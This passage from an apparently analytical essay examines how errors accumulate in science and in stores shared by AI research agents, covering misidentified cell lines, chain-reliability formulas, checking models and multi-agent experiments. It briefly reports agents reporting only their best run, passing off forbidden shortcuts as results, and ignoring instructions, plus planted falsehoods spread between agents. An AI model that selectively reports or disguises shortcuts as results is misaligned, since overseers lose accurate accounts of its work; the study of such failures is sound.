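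Half a century after Gartler's warning, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the affected papers. They found 32,755 articles that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines registered as having no known genuine stock. Other papers had cited these articles more than 500,000 times, excluding self-citations. The articles made up less than 1% of the literature on cells, but the papers citing them may amount to about 10%. Horbach and Halffman stress that not every citing paper contains an error, and that up to a tenth of the articles they counted may not belong in the total.

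Researchers introduced ALVA-31 in 1993 as a new line of prostate cancer cells, but in 2001 others showed that it was identical to an existing prostate line, PC-3. At least 20 later articles still used ALVA-31, the most recent in 2016, and only two articles mentioned the problem. The mistake may have been harmless in some of them, because both labels refer to prostate cancer. But one team tested its result in PC-3 cells to make sure that it was not peculiar to ALVA-31, and wrongly thought it had confirmed the result in a second kind of cell.

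A genetic test can expose a mislabelled cell line, but researchers often do not use it. According to *Cell line authentication*, about 65% of 747 manuscripts submitted to a journal lacked valid proof of the cells' identity. Checks found that 5.2% of the cell lines in these manuscripts were misidentified. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that the use of HeLa-contaminated lines in research on cancers of the upper throat kept growing even after the contamination was officially announced.

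### How citation can make a weak claim look established

Citation can give a claim authority without adding evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, injures the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. Greenberg mapped the citations among all 242 papers in a medical database that addressed this belief, and found that authors cited supporting studies and neglected contrary ones. Some also cited a hypothesis as fact, and others cited papers that repeated the claim without adding data, which made the support look broader than it was.

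The same distortions appeared in grant applications, where researchers sometimes used the claim to justify requests for funding. The claim could therefore influence which experiments researchers ran as well as how people interpreted them. Nissen and colleagues have since modelled how false claims become accepted facts in this way. Ten papers in a research agent's store may all rest on one experiment, and unless the agent traces them back to it, it may count them as ten pieces of evidence.

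### How automated research differs

Errors can spread faster among research agents because agents work faster. If a human project takes a year and a retraction comes five years after publication, as in the nutrition case, five projects can build on each other before the retraction. At AgentRxiv's pace, a laboratory can produce a chain of five projects in under seven hours. A check on an agent's paper would have to finish within the same working day to catch an error as early in the chain.

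Replication is also weaker when agents share a model. In the table above, a second independent study raised the share of true findings to 96% because only 2.5 of 50 false positives survived it. If the second agent runs on the same model as the first and repeats half of its false positives, 25 survive and the share is only 72%. The one-half rate is an assumption, but the ALVA-31 episode shows how two tests that look independent can turn out to be the same test.

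On the other hand, agents can leave far better records than human researchers do. Horbach and Halffman could only estimate how many papers used the wrong cells, partly because many articles do not name their cells in the title, abstract or keywords. An automated system could record every dataset, program and earlier claim that an agent uses, and a search could find all the affected work within seconds. But developers would have to build such records into the store and publish them, and Ding and colleagues found that most currently don't.

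Agents can also rerun computational work for a few dollars, whereas human replication projects have needed hundreds of people and years of work. But a rerun repeats any fault in the data, just as a second experiment on mislabelled cells would. The savings are also smaller in fields that need patients, animals or laboratory materials.

Agents' lack of careers reduces bias less than one might hope. Ioannidis listed financial interests, the pressure to win promotion and attachment to one's own theories among the causes of bias. An agent loses no reputation by withdrawing a claim, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did give up attractive claims. But an agent rewarded for a high score has an incentive to report only its best run, as happened in InnovationEval. The companies and researchers who set agents' goals also have careers and financial interests.

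Agents may respond to corrections better than people do if the correction is attached to the claim. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) gave five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When both versions were dated and the corrected one was labeled as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. The test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer, and it did not involve scientific claims.

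In the same study, Gracia estimated that a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Agents that read the human literature can therefore inherit errors before they read any papers by other agents.

### Can correction still keep pace?

Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, published *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) in August on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Hu argues that science can no longer correct itself, and that it can do so only if people remove errors about as fast as they create them. In the past, errors at least spread slowly, because reviews and textbooks took years to write.

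Hu argues that three developments have ended this protection. Retracted claims persist in the papers that cited them, paper mills supply new errors faster than editors can find them, and language models make restating existing claims almost effortless. With each restatement, the original uncertainty fades and the claim seems better supported. Hu calls the result "synthetic consensus", apparent agreement that comes from repetition rather than independent tests.

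There is good evidence that errors persist, both in journals and beyond them. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that when a journal retracted a paper that Wikipedia already cited, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct the citation. But Hu does not measure how fast errors enter and leave the literature, so the claim that correction has fallen behind remains unproven. Hu's main historical example is a nineteenth-century chemist's mistaken theory that protein fuels muscular work. The theory survived for decades, which shows that correction was slow before AI but does not show that it has slowed since.

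Correction also seems to be speeding up. By Mohasel Arjomandi's count, journals retracted 13,210 papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year, and retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. The increase could reflect more fraud as well as better detection. Citations fall after retraction, and Hsiao and Schneider found that old retracted papers eventually drop out of use. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott showed that language models have also become much better at finding errors.

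One reader replied to Hu that science would still correct itself in the long run. Hu answered that correction is a poor safeguard if it comes after the decisions it should have informed. That objection is stronger for agents, whose next decision may be only minutes away. Hu also proposed sending corrections to every paper, database and model that uses the original claim, which seems sound even if the rates are unknown. In human science, errors have often continued to affect research after they were found. The ALVA-31 mistake was public in 2001, and researchers were still publishing results from those cells fifteen years later.

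## How does one wrong result affect the work built on it?

The damage depends on how many later claims rely on the wrong result, whether they have other support, and whether using the result exposes the mistake. The simplest case is a chain in which every claim relies on the one before it and nobody checks any of them.

### A chain of claims

Call a claim sound if it has neither an own error nor an inherited one. Suppose each claim has an own error with probability ε, and the errors are independent of each other. The last claim in a chain of n is then sound only if all n derivations are correct:

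P(sound) = (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table covers the range of error rates that seems reasonable for current research agents.

| Own error rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied this formula to scientific theories and concluded that fallible thinkers should avoid long chains of reasoning. He also pointed out that a chain of reasoning can be less reliable than its weakest link, as in the 36% example, where every link is 95% reliable.

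Errors may not be independent, however. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold whether or not they are. A chain is at most as reliable as its weakest step and at least as reliable as 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For five claims at ε = 0.05, the chain's reliability must lie between 75% and 95%. For twenty claims, the range widens to between 0% and 95%.

For a given number of errors, more chains are error-free when the errors cluster, because a second error in an already broken chain does no further harm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found some clustering in language models' reasoning, where a step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one. That much clustering makes little difference, since about 53% of 20-step chains would be error-free at those rates, compared with 51% if the same number of errors fell independently.

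### Claims that need several others, and claims that need only one

If a claim needs several earlier claims, the exponent in the formula is the number of distinct claims behind it, including itself, and not the number of steps. Suppose every claim needs three others, going back three steps. If none of them overlap, the last claim rests on 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 earlier claims. Counting itself, the exponent is 40, and at ε = 0.05 the claim is sound only 13% of the time. The last claim in a simple chain of the same depth has an exponent of four and is sound 81% of the time. Overlap reduces the exponent. If the 27 oldest claims were all the same claim, there would be only 14 distinct claims, and the last would be sound 49% of the time.

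A claim may also have several support sets, which are groups of sources that together suffice to justify it. The claim stays justified until all of its support sets fail. If m independent support sets each fail with probability q, they all fail with probability q^m. For example, at ε = 0.05, a chain of ten claims fails about 40% of the time, but two independent chains of ten to the same conclusion both fail only about 16% of the time.

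Wimsatt explained why scientific theories survive the contradictions they contain. When an assumption fails, the results that depend on it fall "like a string of dominoes," but the collapse stops at a result with independent support.

A medical conclusion that rests on several studies can still change when some of them are retracted. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, after removing retracted clinical trials. This changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of ten studies as in those of twenty or more.

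Most of the meta-analyses' conclusions survived, but pooling trials protects a conclusion less well than separate evidence that supports it on its own. A wrong trial pulls the average towards its own result even if all the other trials are sound. In 15.7% of the meta-analyses, the size of the effect changed by more than half.

### Why position matters

In the graph below, an arrow runs from each claim to the claims that use it. Claim 6 needs either claim 3 or claim 7, and no other claim uses claim 8.

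```
        +--> 2 --+--> 4
        |        +--> 5
  1 ----+
        +--> 3 -----> 6 <----- 7          8
```

Each claim has a 5% chance of an own error.

| Claim | What it needs | Chance that it is sound | Claims that fail if it alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 95.0% | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 90.3% | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 90.3% | None, because 6 still has 7 |
| 4, 5 | 2 | 85.7% | None |
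| 6 | 3 or 7 | 94.5% | None |
| 7 | Nothing | 95.0% | None, because 6 still has 3 |
| 8 | Nothing | 95.0% | None |

Claims 1 and 8 are equally likely to be wrong, but an error in claim 1 carries over to four other claims and one in claim 8 to none. About two thirds of the inherited errors in this graph come from claim 1.

The contrast is greater when fifty studies need the same result. At ε = 0.05, there is a 5% chance that all fifty inherit an error from it. If each study relied on a different result, two or three would typically inherit an error, and it would be practically impossible for all fifty to do so. The average number of spoiled studies is 2.5 in both cases, but preventing the damage would require checking one result in the first case and fifty in the second.

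*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong answer affects later ones when AI agents analyse data about fictional companies. Each agent received a set of related questions and could use one answer to work out another. In one run, the agent had to sort advertising images by subject and found at most four of the six subjects. Its answers to four later questions, about topics such as customer groups and budgets, also fell short.

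Across four systems, each error that spread spoiled about two further answers. In the advertising-image task, one system lost 30% of the available points to isolated errors and nothing to errors that spread. Another system running on the same model lost 23% to isolated errors but 41% overall, because some of its mistakes were in answers it reused. These tests involved one agent reusing its own answers, so they do not show how errors pass between agents.

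When an early result is wrong, there is more time for other work to build on it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced unsupported statements through the work of agents that search the web and write reports. It found that chains of errors in the systems from Google and OpenAI often began with an early fabrication. Wide use of a result can also lead to more use. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) modelled the growth of knowledge, with and without effective checks, and assumed that a new claim is more likely to build on one that others already use. In the model, a claim that nine others build on directly is ten times as likely to attract the next one as a claim with none, whether or not it is true.

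### Why the chain formula often overstates the harm

A wrong claim does not always ruin the work that builds on it, although the formula assumes it does. In two of the three AvalancheBench tasks, 29% to 64% of the answers that should have built on a wrong shared answer failed because of it, depending on the task and the system. Sometimes the agent did not reuse the wrong answer, and sometimes the later question did not need the part that was wrong. For example, some agents listed two real and two spurious gaps in a company's documentation, but a later question concerned only the real ones.

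Let h be the probability that a wrong premise spoils the next claim. The probability x that the nth claim is wrong is then:

x(n) = ε + (1 − ε) × h × x(n − 1)

If h is 1, this reduces to the chain formula, and the error rate climbs towards 100%. If h is less than 1, the error rate levels off at ε / (1 − (1 − ε)h). With ε = 0.05, it levels off at 7% for h = 0.29 and at 13% for h = 0.64, whereas the chain formula gives 64% after twenty claims. Nobody knows h for research agents that share a store, and the error rate is sensitive to it, levelling off at 34% for h = 0.9.

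One reason for a low h is that researchers often use a finding only as a hint or as background. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) traced the citations of a 2012 paper about a protein's role in cell death, which *Nature* retracted after other groups failed to reproduce it. Its citation network grew to 1,626 papers, of which 57 cited it directly. The original studies among those 57 cited it 35 times, 31 times in the introduction or discussion and four times in the methods or results. Van der Vet and Nijveen then searched the indirect citations for papers on the same subject, read the ten they found, and did not see the retracted claim in any of them. This was only one case, though, and the retracted omega-3 trial did reach some papers that had not cited it.

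A long list of references can therefore make a chain look longer than it is. If a paper cites twenty claims but needs only two, the exponent should be 3, not 21. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that errors in text generated by language models do not compound with every word fragment, because only 5% to 10% of the fragments depend on distant context.

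A conclusion can also be true despite a bad premise, as with agent C's claim about more training data. The chain formula gives the probability that a claim's justification is intact, which is lower than the probability that the claim is true. If a question has two possible answers and a broken argument leads to the right one half the time, the twentieth claim in the 36% example is true 68% of the time. The retracted *Nature* finding may also be correct, since two later papers by other researchers support it.

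### When using a result exposes the error

Researchers may also discover a wrong result when an experiment that relies on it fails. For *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 scientists who review submissions for the journal *Science*. These scientists rarely repeated an experiment just to test it, but they often repeated the parts they wanted to build on. They regarded a failure as strong evidence against the original claim in fields with standard equipment and procedures, but in fields such as cell biology, a failure could just as well come from a difference in materials or skill.

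Many failed attempts to build on earlier findings never became public. One endocrinologist estimated that about half of the findings their laboratory tried to build on did not work well enough to pursue. The laboratory moved on from these without deciding whether the original claims were wrong, so another laboratory could try the same thing without knowing about the earlier failure.

Suppose each use of a wrong result has a probability d of exposing the error publicly. The error survives k uses with probability (1 − d)^k. If fifty studies use the result one after another and d is 0.1, on average about ten will use it before the error is exposed. If d is 0.01, about forty will. Heavy use therefore increases both the possible damage and the chance of discovery. But if fifty agents start at the same time, all of them will have used the result before any of them can warn the others.

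Some ways of using a result cannot reveal that it is wrong. Agents B, C and D never tried another learning rate, so their experiments could not have contradicted A's result. An agent that varied the learning rate would have had a good chance of noticing the error.

### When the formula understates the harm

Alternative supports protect a claim only if they fail independently. In the graph above, claim 6 has a 5.5% chance of being unsound. Suppose claim 7 also relies on claim 1, perhaps because both studies used the same faulty dataset. Claim 6 still seems to have two supports, but its chance of being unsound rises to 10%. Wimsatt called this "illusory robustness".

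A rare fault shared by several supporting results can matter more than all their separate faults. Three independent results that each fail 5% of the time all fail together about once in 8,000 cases. If one percentage point of that 5% comes from a fault that affects all three at once, they all fail about once in 100 cases. Adding more results with the same fault hardly lowers that rate. Agents that run on the same model may share many such faults.

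The formula also leaves out research that never happens because of a false negative, a report that something does not work when it does. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in research, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The cause was a large, unnecessary matrix in the code. Once the agent replaced it, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

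In a shared store, that first conclusion would have had the same effect as a good idea wrongly listed as a dead end in AutoScientists. Such a false negative may have no results that depend on it. It would then look harmless by the measure used for the graph, and nobody would discover the error by building on it.

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a shared store in which one agent records why each attempt failed, so that a project tries each failed route only once. Before the next experiment, a research agent must accept or reject every record and justify the decision. The agent can therefore question a bad record, but it may still be convinced by one that attributes a failure to the method when the fault was in the code.

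Agents do not always obey such records. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that one system tested training for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failure not to be repeated. That wasted computing time, but if the original verdict had been wrong, the repeated tests could have revealed it. In the case study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, an agent concluded from a few failures that no useful signal existed and never restarted with a new approach, although it could have given the problem to subagents that knew nothing of the failures. The researchers note that they had required a paper and offered no option to give up, which may have encouraged this.

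Retesting every failed idea would take many tests for each good idea recovered. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work, and a test detects a working idea 80% of the time and never approves a bad one. The list of failures then contains 2 good ideas and 90 bad ones. Retesting all 92 would recover 1.6 good ideas on average, which is nearly 60 tests for each. It makes more sense to start with the ideas that failed because a program crashed or that had only one brief trial.

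### What to measure

Four quantities would largely predict the damage: the error rate, the length of the chain, the number of studies that depend on the result, and the chance that each use exposes an error. An agent deciding whether to trust a claim mainly needs the error rate and the length of the chain behind it. Someone deciding which claims to check also needs the number of dependent studies and the chance of exposure. For example, if fifty studies would use a result in turn and its error rate is 5%, the expected number that use it while it is wrong is about 0.5 if each use has a 10% chance of exposing an error, and about 2 if that chance is 1%.

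Audits already give rough error rates. Counting dependents and measuring chains would require a store to record which claims each result relies on, because citations also include many claims that the result does not need. The chance that a user of a wrong result will discover the error is the least known of the four quantities. Researchers could estimate it from results that later proved wrong, by dividing the number of users who reported a problem by the number who had used the result. Agents would have to report failed attempts, which people often leave unpublished.

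## How much checking stops errors from accumulating?

In the main mathematical model of this problem, every error eventually disappears if nine in ten new claims trigger a check that goes back five steps. This holds for all error rates that seem reasonable for current research agents. If fewer than one in seven new claims trigger a check, some errors can survive forever, no matter how far back the checks go. Nobody has proved what happens in between. The model also assumes that checks never reject a correct claim and that the store records every dependency, and communities of agents are unlikely to meet either condition.

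### The model and a five-claim example

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call their model the cumulative knowledge process. It starts with one sound claim and adds others one at a time, in four steps:

1. The new claim attaches to one earlier claim, on which it depends. The chance of attaching to a given claim is proportional to one plus the number of claims already built directly on it. Withdrawn claims do not count and attract no new ones.
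2. With probability ε, the new claim contains an own error, which nobody notices yet.
3. With probability p, a check follows. It examines the new claim's derivation and then the claims behind it, up to k steps back. This k is the checking depth.
4. If the check meets an own error or a claim that is already withdrawn, it stops there and withdraws every claim on the path, from that point down to the new claim.

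In this example, k is 2 and claim 2 contains an own error:

```
  1 ----> 2 ----> 3 ----> 5
          |
          +-----> 4
```

Claims 2, 3 and 4 enter the store unchecked. Claim 2 contains a mistake, which claims 3 and 4 inherit even though their own derivations are correct. Claim 5 could attach to any of claims 1 to 4, which have weights 2, 3, 1 and 1. It is most likely to attach to claim 2, with probability 3/7, because two other claims already use it. Suppose that claim 5 attaches to claim 3 instead and triggers a check. The check finds nothing wrong in the derivations of claims 5 and 3, then finds the mistake in claim 2 and withdraws claims 2, 3 and 5.

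Claim 4 remains in the store because it was not on the path. Claims 1 and 4 now each have a weight of 1, so the next claim has a 50% chance of inheriting an error that a check has already found. If that claim also triggers a check, that check will reach the withdrawn claim 2 and remove claim 4 too. With a depth of 1, the check on claim 5 would have ended at claim 3 and found nothing.

### When a single error dies out

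Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first studied a simple version in which the first claim is false and later claims add no errors of their own. Every claim is then unsound, so the only question is whether checking eventually removes them all.

| Checking probability p | Checking depth k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 | 5 or more | The error dies out with certainty |
| At most 1/4 | 2 or more, even unlimited | The error can survive for ever |
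| Anything below 1 | 2 | The error can survive for ever |
| Between 1/4 and 6/7 | 5 or more | Open |
| Above 1/4 | 3 or 4 | Open |

"Can survive" means that survival has a probability above zero. Even then, a lucky early check may remove the error.

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) proves that more checking never helps an error survive in the simple version. Each depth of 5 or more therefore has a single threshold for p, between 1/4 and 6/7, above which the error always dies out.

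The proof that errors die out uses a score, called a potential, that falls on average. After some withdrawals, the remaining unsound claims form separate fragments, each with an oldest claim at the top. For a claim v, let |v| be the number of steps back to the top of its fragment, and let d(v) be one plus the number of live claims built directly on it. The score is:

Φ = the sum of d(v) × 2^|v| over all live unsound claims

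Every remaining false claim adds at least 1 to the score Φ, so the error is gone when Φ reaches 0. A single false claim has a score of 1. If a second claim builds on it without a check, the score rises to 4, with 2 from each claim. A check removes both claims and lowers the score to 0. If a check happens with probability p, the average score is 4(1 − p), which is 4/7 when p is 6/7.

In a large fragment, a check that exposes the top claim removes it. Every remaining claim moves at least one step closer to a top, so the fragment's score at least halves. Let D be the sum of d(v) over the fragment. The chance of such a check is at least (2k − 3)p/D, because the new claim must attach near the top. Unchecked growth adds at most 3Φ/D on average. The expected change is therefore below:

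(Φ/D) × (3 − (2k − 3)p/2)

This cannot be positive if (2k − 3)p is at least 6. At p = 6/7, that condition holds when k is at least 5. At k = 4, p would have to be at least 6/5, which is impossible, so this argument is inconclusive for that case.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues originally gave the minimum depth as 4. They raised it to 5 in a revision that corrected several errors two readers had found in the proofs. If the top claim of a fragment is correctly derived from a withdrawn claim, a check has to go one step further back, to the withdrawn claim, to find the problem.

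The same difficulty explains why a depth of 2 fails. Suppose claim X depends on a withdrawn claim, and only claim Y builds on X. If an agent builds on Y and triggers a check, the check covers Y and X, which are both correctly derived, and stops one step short of the withdrawn claim. Only a check triggered by a new claim built directly on X would reach it. Until that happens, agents can keep adding claims below Y without exposing the error. The chance that no agent builds on X during the next t additions is at least about 1/t, which falls so slowly that the fragment's average size before exposure is infinite. Exposure then leaves many smaller fragments in which the same thing can happen.

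Infrequent checks fail, however deep they go, because each check clears only one path while the error spreads along many. More than half of the new claims in a fragment build on a claim that others already use, and each of these starts a new branch. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that the total number of fragments and branch ends grows on average when p, the probability of a check, is at most 1/4.

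### When new errors keep arriving

In the general model, any new claim may contain an own error, so the store is never free of errors. Errors "die out" here if checks eventually withdraw each wrong claim and everything that depends on it. For k of at least 5, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' condition for this works out as:

p > (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε)

When it holds, the average number of undetected unsound claims is less than ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) times the average number of sound ones. This bound is close to the best possible, because new errors enter unchecked at a rate of ε(1 − p) and take time to find.

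They also proved that errors can survive if p is below 1/(7 − 6ε). Brandenberger and colleagues proved the same whenever p is below ε, which is a stronger result for error rates above 1/6. They argued that each newly introduced error adds one source of unsound claims and each check removes at most one, so the sources accumulate if errors are more frequent than checks.

| Own error rate ε | Errors can survive if p is below | Errors die out if p is above | Undetected unsound claims per 100 sound ones at p = 0.9 |
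|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 86% | Under 0.3 |
| 5% | 15% | 87% | Under 0.6 |
| 15% | 16% | 88% | Under 1.8 |
| 30% | 30% | 89% | Under 4.3 |

The error rate barely affects how often claims must be checked for errors to die out, but it does affect how many errors go undetected. With an error rate ε of 5% and no checks, about 18% of the first 1,000 claims would be unsound. This share is lower than in a long chain because new claims tend to build on popular older ones, so the average claim is only about four steps from the start.

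### The cost of frequent and deep checks

A check five steps back examines up to six derivations, so with p at 0.9, a store would need up to 5.4 examinations for each new claim. Checking would add up to about half to the work of research if examining a derivation takes a tenth as much work as producing one, and up to 5.4 times the work of the research if it takes as much.

Much of this checking is repeated because the model doesn't include a record of which derivations have already passed. With such a record and flawless checkers, no derivation would need to be checked more than once. Repeated checks are useful mainly when checkers miss errors.

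Deeper checks can partly make up for infrequent ones. In the simple version, if the probability p that a new claim triggers a check is at least 12/(2k − 3), where k is the depth of the check, the largest fragment of undetected claims makes up a shrinking share of everything ever added, even if the error never dies out. But this guarantee has little practical value. If one claim in six triggered a check, the depth would have to be at least 38, and the proved limit on the fragment's size would exceed the size of the whole store until the store held more than 10^17 claims.

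The required frequency is high largely because each check withdraws only one path. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption for human science, where someone who finds an error has no time to contact everyone who relied on it and no central agency does so. A shared store could notify them automatically. If withdrawing a claim also withdrew everything that depended on it, any positive p would be enough in this model, though possibly only after a very long time, because each error keeps attracting direct users and one of them will eventually trigger a check.

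### Several premises, hostile contributors and missed errors

Brandenberger and colleagues extended the model to stores in which a claim may depend on several earlier ones. They found that sufficiently frequent and deep checks still eliminate errors for all the rules they studied for choosing premises, which range from picking any live claim with equal probability to favouring popular ones as before. They also mention AI agents that contribute to a shared body of knowledge as a setting where such errors need control.

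The result fails if agents favour popular claims too strongly. If a claim's weight grows as fast as the cube of the number of its users, errors can survive regardless of the other settings. Almost all new work may then build on one claim that is too far from the original mistake for any check to reach it. Agents that all build on the method with the highest score could produce a similar pattern.

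Additional premises can make an error easier to find. In the simple version with four premises per claim, checking to a depth of 2 is enough if an agent checks back through each premise with a probability of at least 7/8. These checks also detect whether the last claim they reach has a withdrawn premise, so they effectively look one step further than in the original model. But extra premises help here because all of them are unsound, so each is another route to the mistake. In a real store, they also give a claim more ways to inherit an error.

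Brandenberger and colleagues also simulated the simple version with one, two and five premises. Each simulation began with a chain of 25 claims, the first of which was false, and they ran 20 trials for every combination of settings. The results suggested that errors die out more easily when checks are more frequent, checks are deeper and claims have more premises, but this has not been proved for claims with several premises.

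The extended model includes hostile contributors. Each new claim has a probability q of coming from an adversary, who chooses its premises, decides whether it contains an error and runs no check. Errors still die out if q is small enough. With ε at 5%, p at 0.9, sufficiently deep checks and one premise per hostile claim, the proved condition holds for q up to about 4%. With three premises per hostile claim, the proved limit is below 3%.

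Checkers may also miss errors. If a checker recognises a claim's own error with probability c when examining it, the results hold with p × c in place of p. In the simple version with one premise per claim, p × c must be at least 6/7. Checkers must therefore catch about 86% of the errors they examine if the store checks every new claim, and about 95% if it checks 90% of new claims.

This calculation assumes that later checks can catch errors that earlier ones missed. At the Station, the simulated institute described earlier, the reviewer agent examines each paper only on submission, which corresponds to p = 1 with a depth of 0. Suppose such a reviewer catches 80% of claims' own errors and ε is 5%. It then misses errors in 1% of claims, and these accumulate as if nobody checked. Under the model's growth rules, about 4% of claims would be unsound after 1,000 additions and 7% after a million.

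### When failed tests stay unpublished

In both models, everyone learns immediately when a check finds an error. Human researchers often do not publish checks that find errors, and *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models the consequences. In it, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and readers update their confidence after each published result until the community accepts the claim as fact or rejects it.

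In one example, the claim is false and readers initially give it a 10% chance of being true. A test wrongly supports a false claim 20% of the time and wrongly contradicts a true one 40% of the time. Researchers publish every positive result but only 10% of the negative ones. Of 100 tests, 20 are positive and 80 are negative, but researchers publish only 8 of the negative ones. Readers see 28 results, 71% of which support the false claim.

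Readers who don't know about the missing results treat each positive one as tripling the odds that the claim is true (0.6/0.2) and each negative one as halving them (0.4/0.8). After five positive and two negative results, a typical mix, their confidence rises from 10% to 87%. In this example, researchers would have to publish about 40% of negative results before readers tended to move towards rejecting the claim.

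The 10% figure is realistic for at least one field. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and presented another 5 as positive.

A shared store could avoid this problem by automatically recording every test, including failed ones. If agents choose what to report, as they did when they submitted only their best runs in InnovationEval, extra tests may strengthen a false claim. Nissen and colleagues found that true and false claims are easier to tell apart if negative results become easier to publish as a claim approaches acceptance. A store could do something similar by displaying failed tests of widely used claims most prominently.

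### Where agent communities depart from the model

The models assume that errors are independent of one another, and that checkers' failures to notice them are too. But agents that run on the same language model may share blind spots. If every checker misses the same fifth of claims' own errors, the store does no better than one whose reviewer misses a fifth of errors at submission. With ε at 5%, about 4% of the first 1,000 claims would be unsound. Reducing that figure would require a different kind of checker, because more frequent or deeper checks would miss the same errors.

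The assumption that checks never reject a sound claim may matter even more, because frequent checks multiply false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the sound derivations it examines, a check covering six of them raises a false alarm 26% of the time. If fifty studies build directly on a sound claim and 90% of them trigger checks, the claim has a nearly 90% chance of being wrongly withdrawn. Later checks would then withdraw other sound claims that depend on it. The theorems do not cover checkers that wrongly reject sound claims, and beyond some point more checking would probably lose more knowledge than it protected.

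A store could require two independent checkers to agree before it withdraws a claim. The false alarm rate per derivation would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the popular claim's risk of wrongful withdrawal would fall to about 11%. But if each checker catches 96% of errors, both catch a given error only 92% of the time. With p at 0.9, p × c falls from 0.86 to 0.83, which is below the proved threshold of 6/7. The store would have to check more often to get back above it.

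Checks also need a record of what each claim depends on. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies are hard to understand and control in the scientific literature. If a store records each dependency with 90% probability, a check has a 59% chance of being able to trace an error five steps back. At 80%, the chance is 33%. In the learning-rate example, a check on B's study would not reach A's claim if B used the value without recording its source.

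If a claim is recorded as depending on a premise it doesn't need, a check may withdraw the claim when that premise fails. The models also treat every premise as essential, so a claim with two independent sets of support would be removed from the store when only one set failed.

Finally, claims in the model arrive one at a time, and each check finishes before the next claim appears. The theorems do not establish how much additional checking would make up for the delays when agents work in parallel.

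## Do errors spread when agents share their findings?

Experiments from 2026 show that errors often spread between agents, and that whether an error spreads depends heavily on how it is presented. In one study, a plain false claim inserted into the agents' messages rarely reached their final result. But a false statement that seems to come from an authority, or a forbidden shortcut that an automated check has accepted, can spread to most agents in a group.

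Most of the experiments involve one of three kinds of error: honest mistakes, false claims that the experimenters planted, and shortcuts that agents passed off as results.

### Honest mistakes

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims along chains of five agents. They chose claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but received nothing to verify the claim with. The agents ran on five small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

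When one model filled all five places in the chain, 75% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent and 63% after the fifth. The share of statements that went beyond the original claim rose from 21% to 31%. In a chain of five different models, only 31% of the claims kept their meaning to the end, and 59% of the final statements had no support. More than half of the loss of meaning occurred at the fourth place, which Mistral 7B always occupied. Because the order of the models never changed, this result doesn't show that mixing models is harmful. When each claim carried a record of its source and status, about 96% survived both kinds of chain.

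Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote and revised answers on ten topics. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported and false content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some correct content too.

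The improvement may have little to do with revision. Llama's average score over the whole study was also 0.272, which suggests that Llama always came last and made fewer errors than the other two models.

The two studies also gave agents different information. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents saw the original question and every earlier answer, so they could correct a mistake, while Cao and Dou's agents saw only the latest summary. A research agent can also run an experiment, but it has to choose to.

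### Planted falsehoods

Planting an error lets researchers control what is wrong and which agents see it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which every agent was trying to answer correctly but some had read a misleading passage. In each group, three agents debated commonsense, factual or moral questions for up to five turns. All three ran on the same open-weight model, either Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

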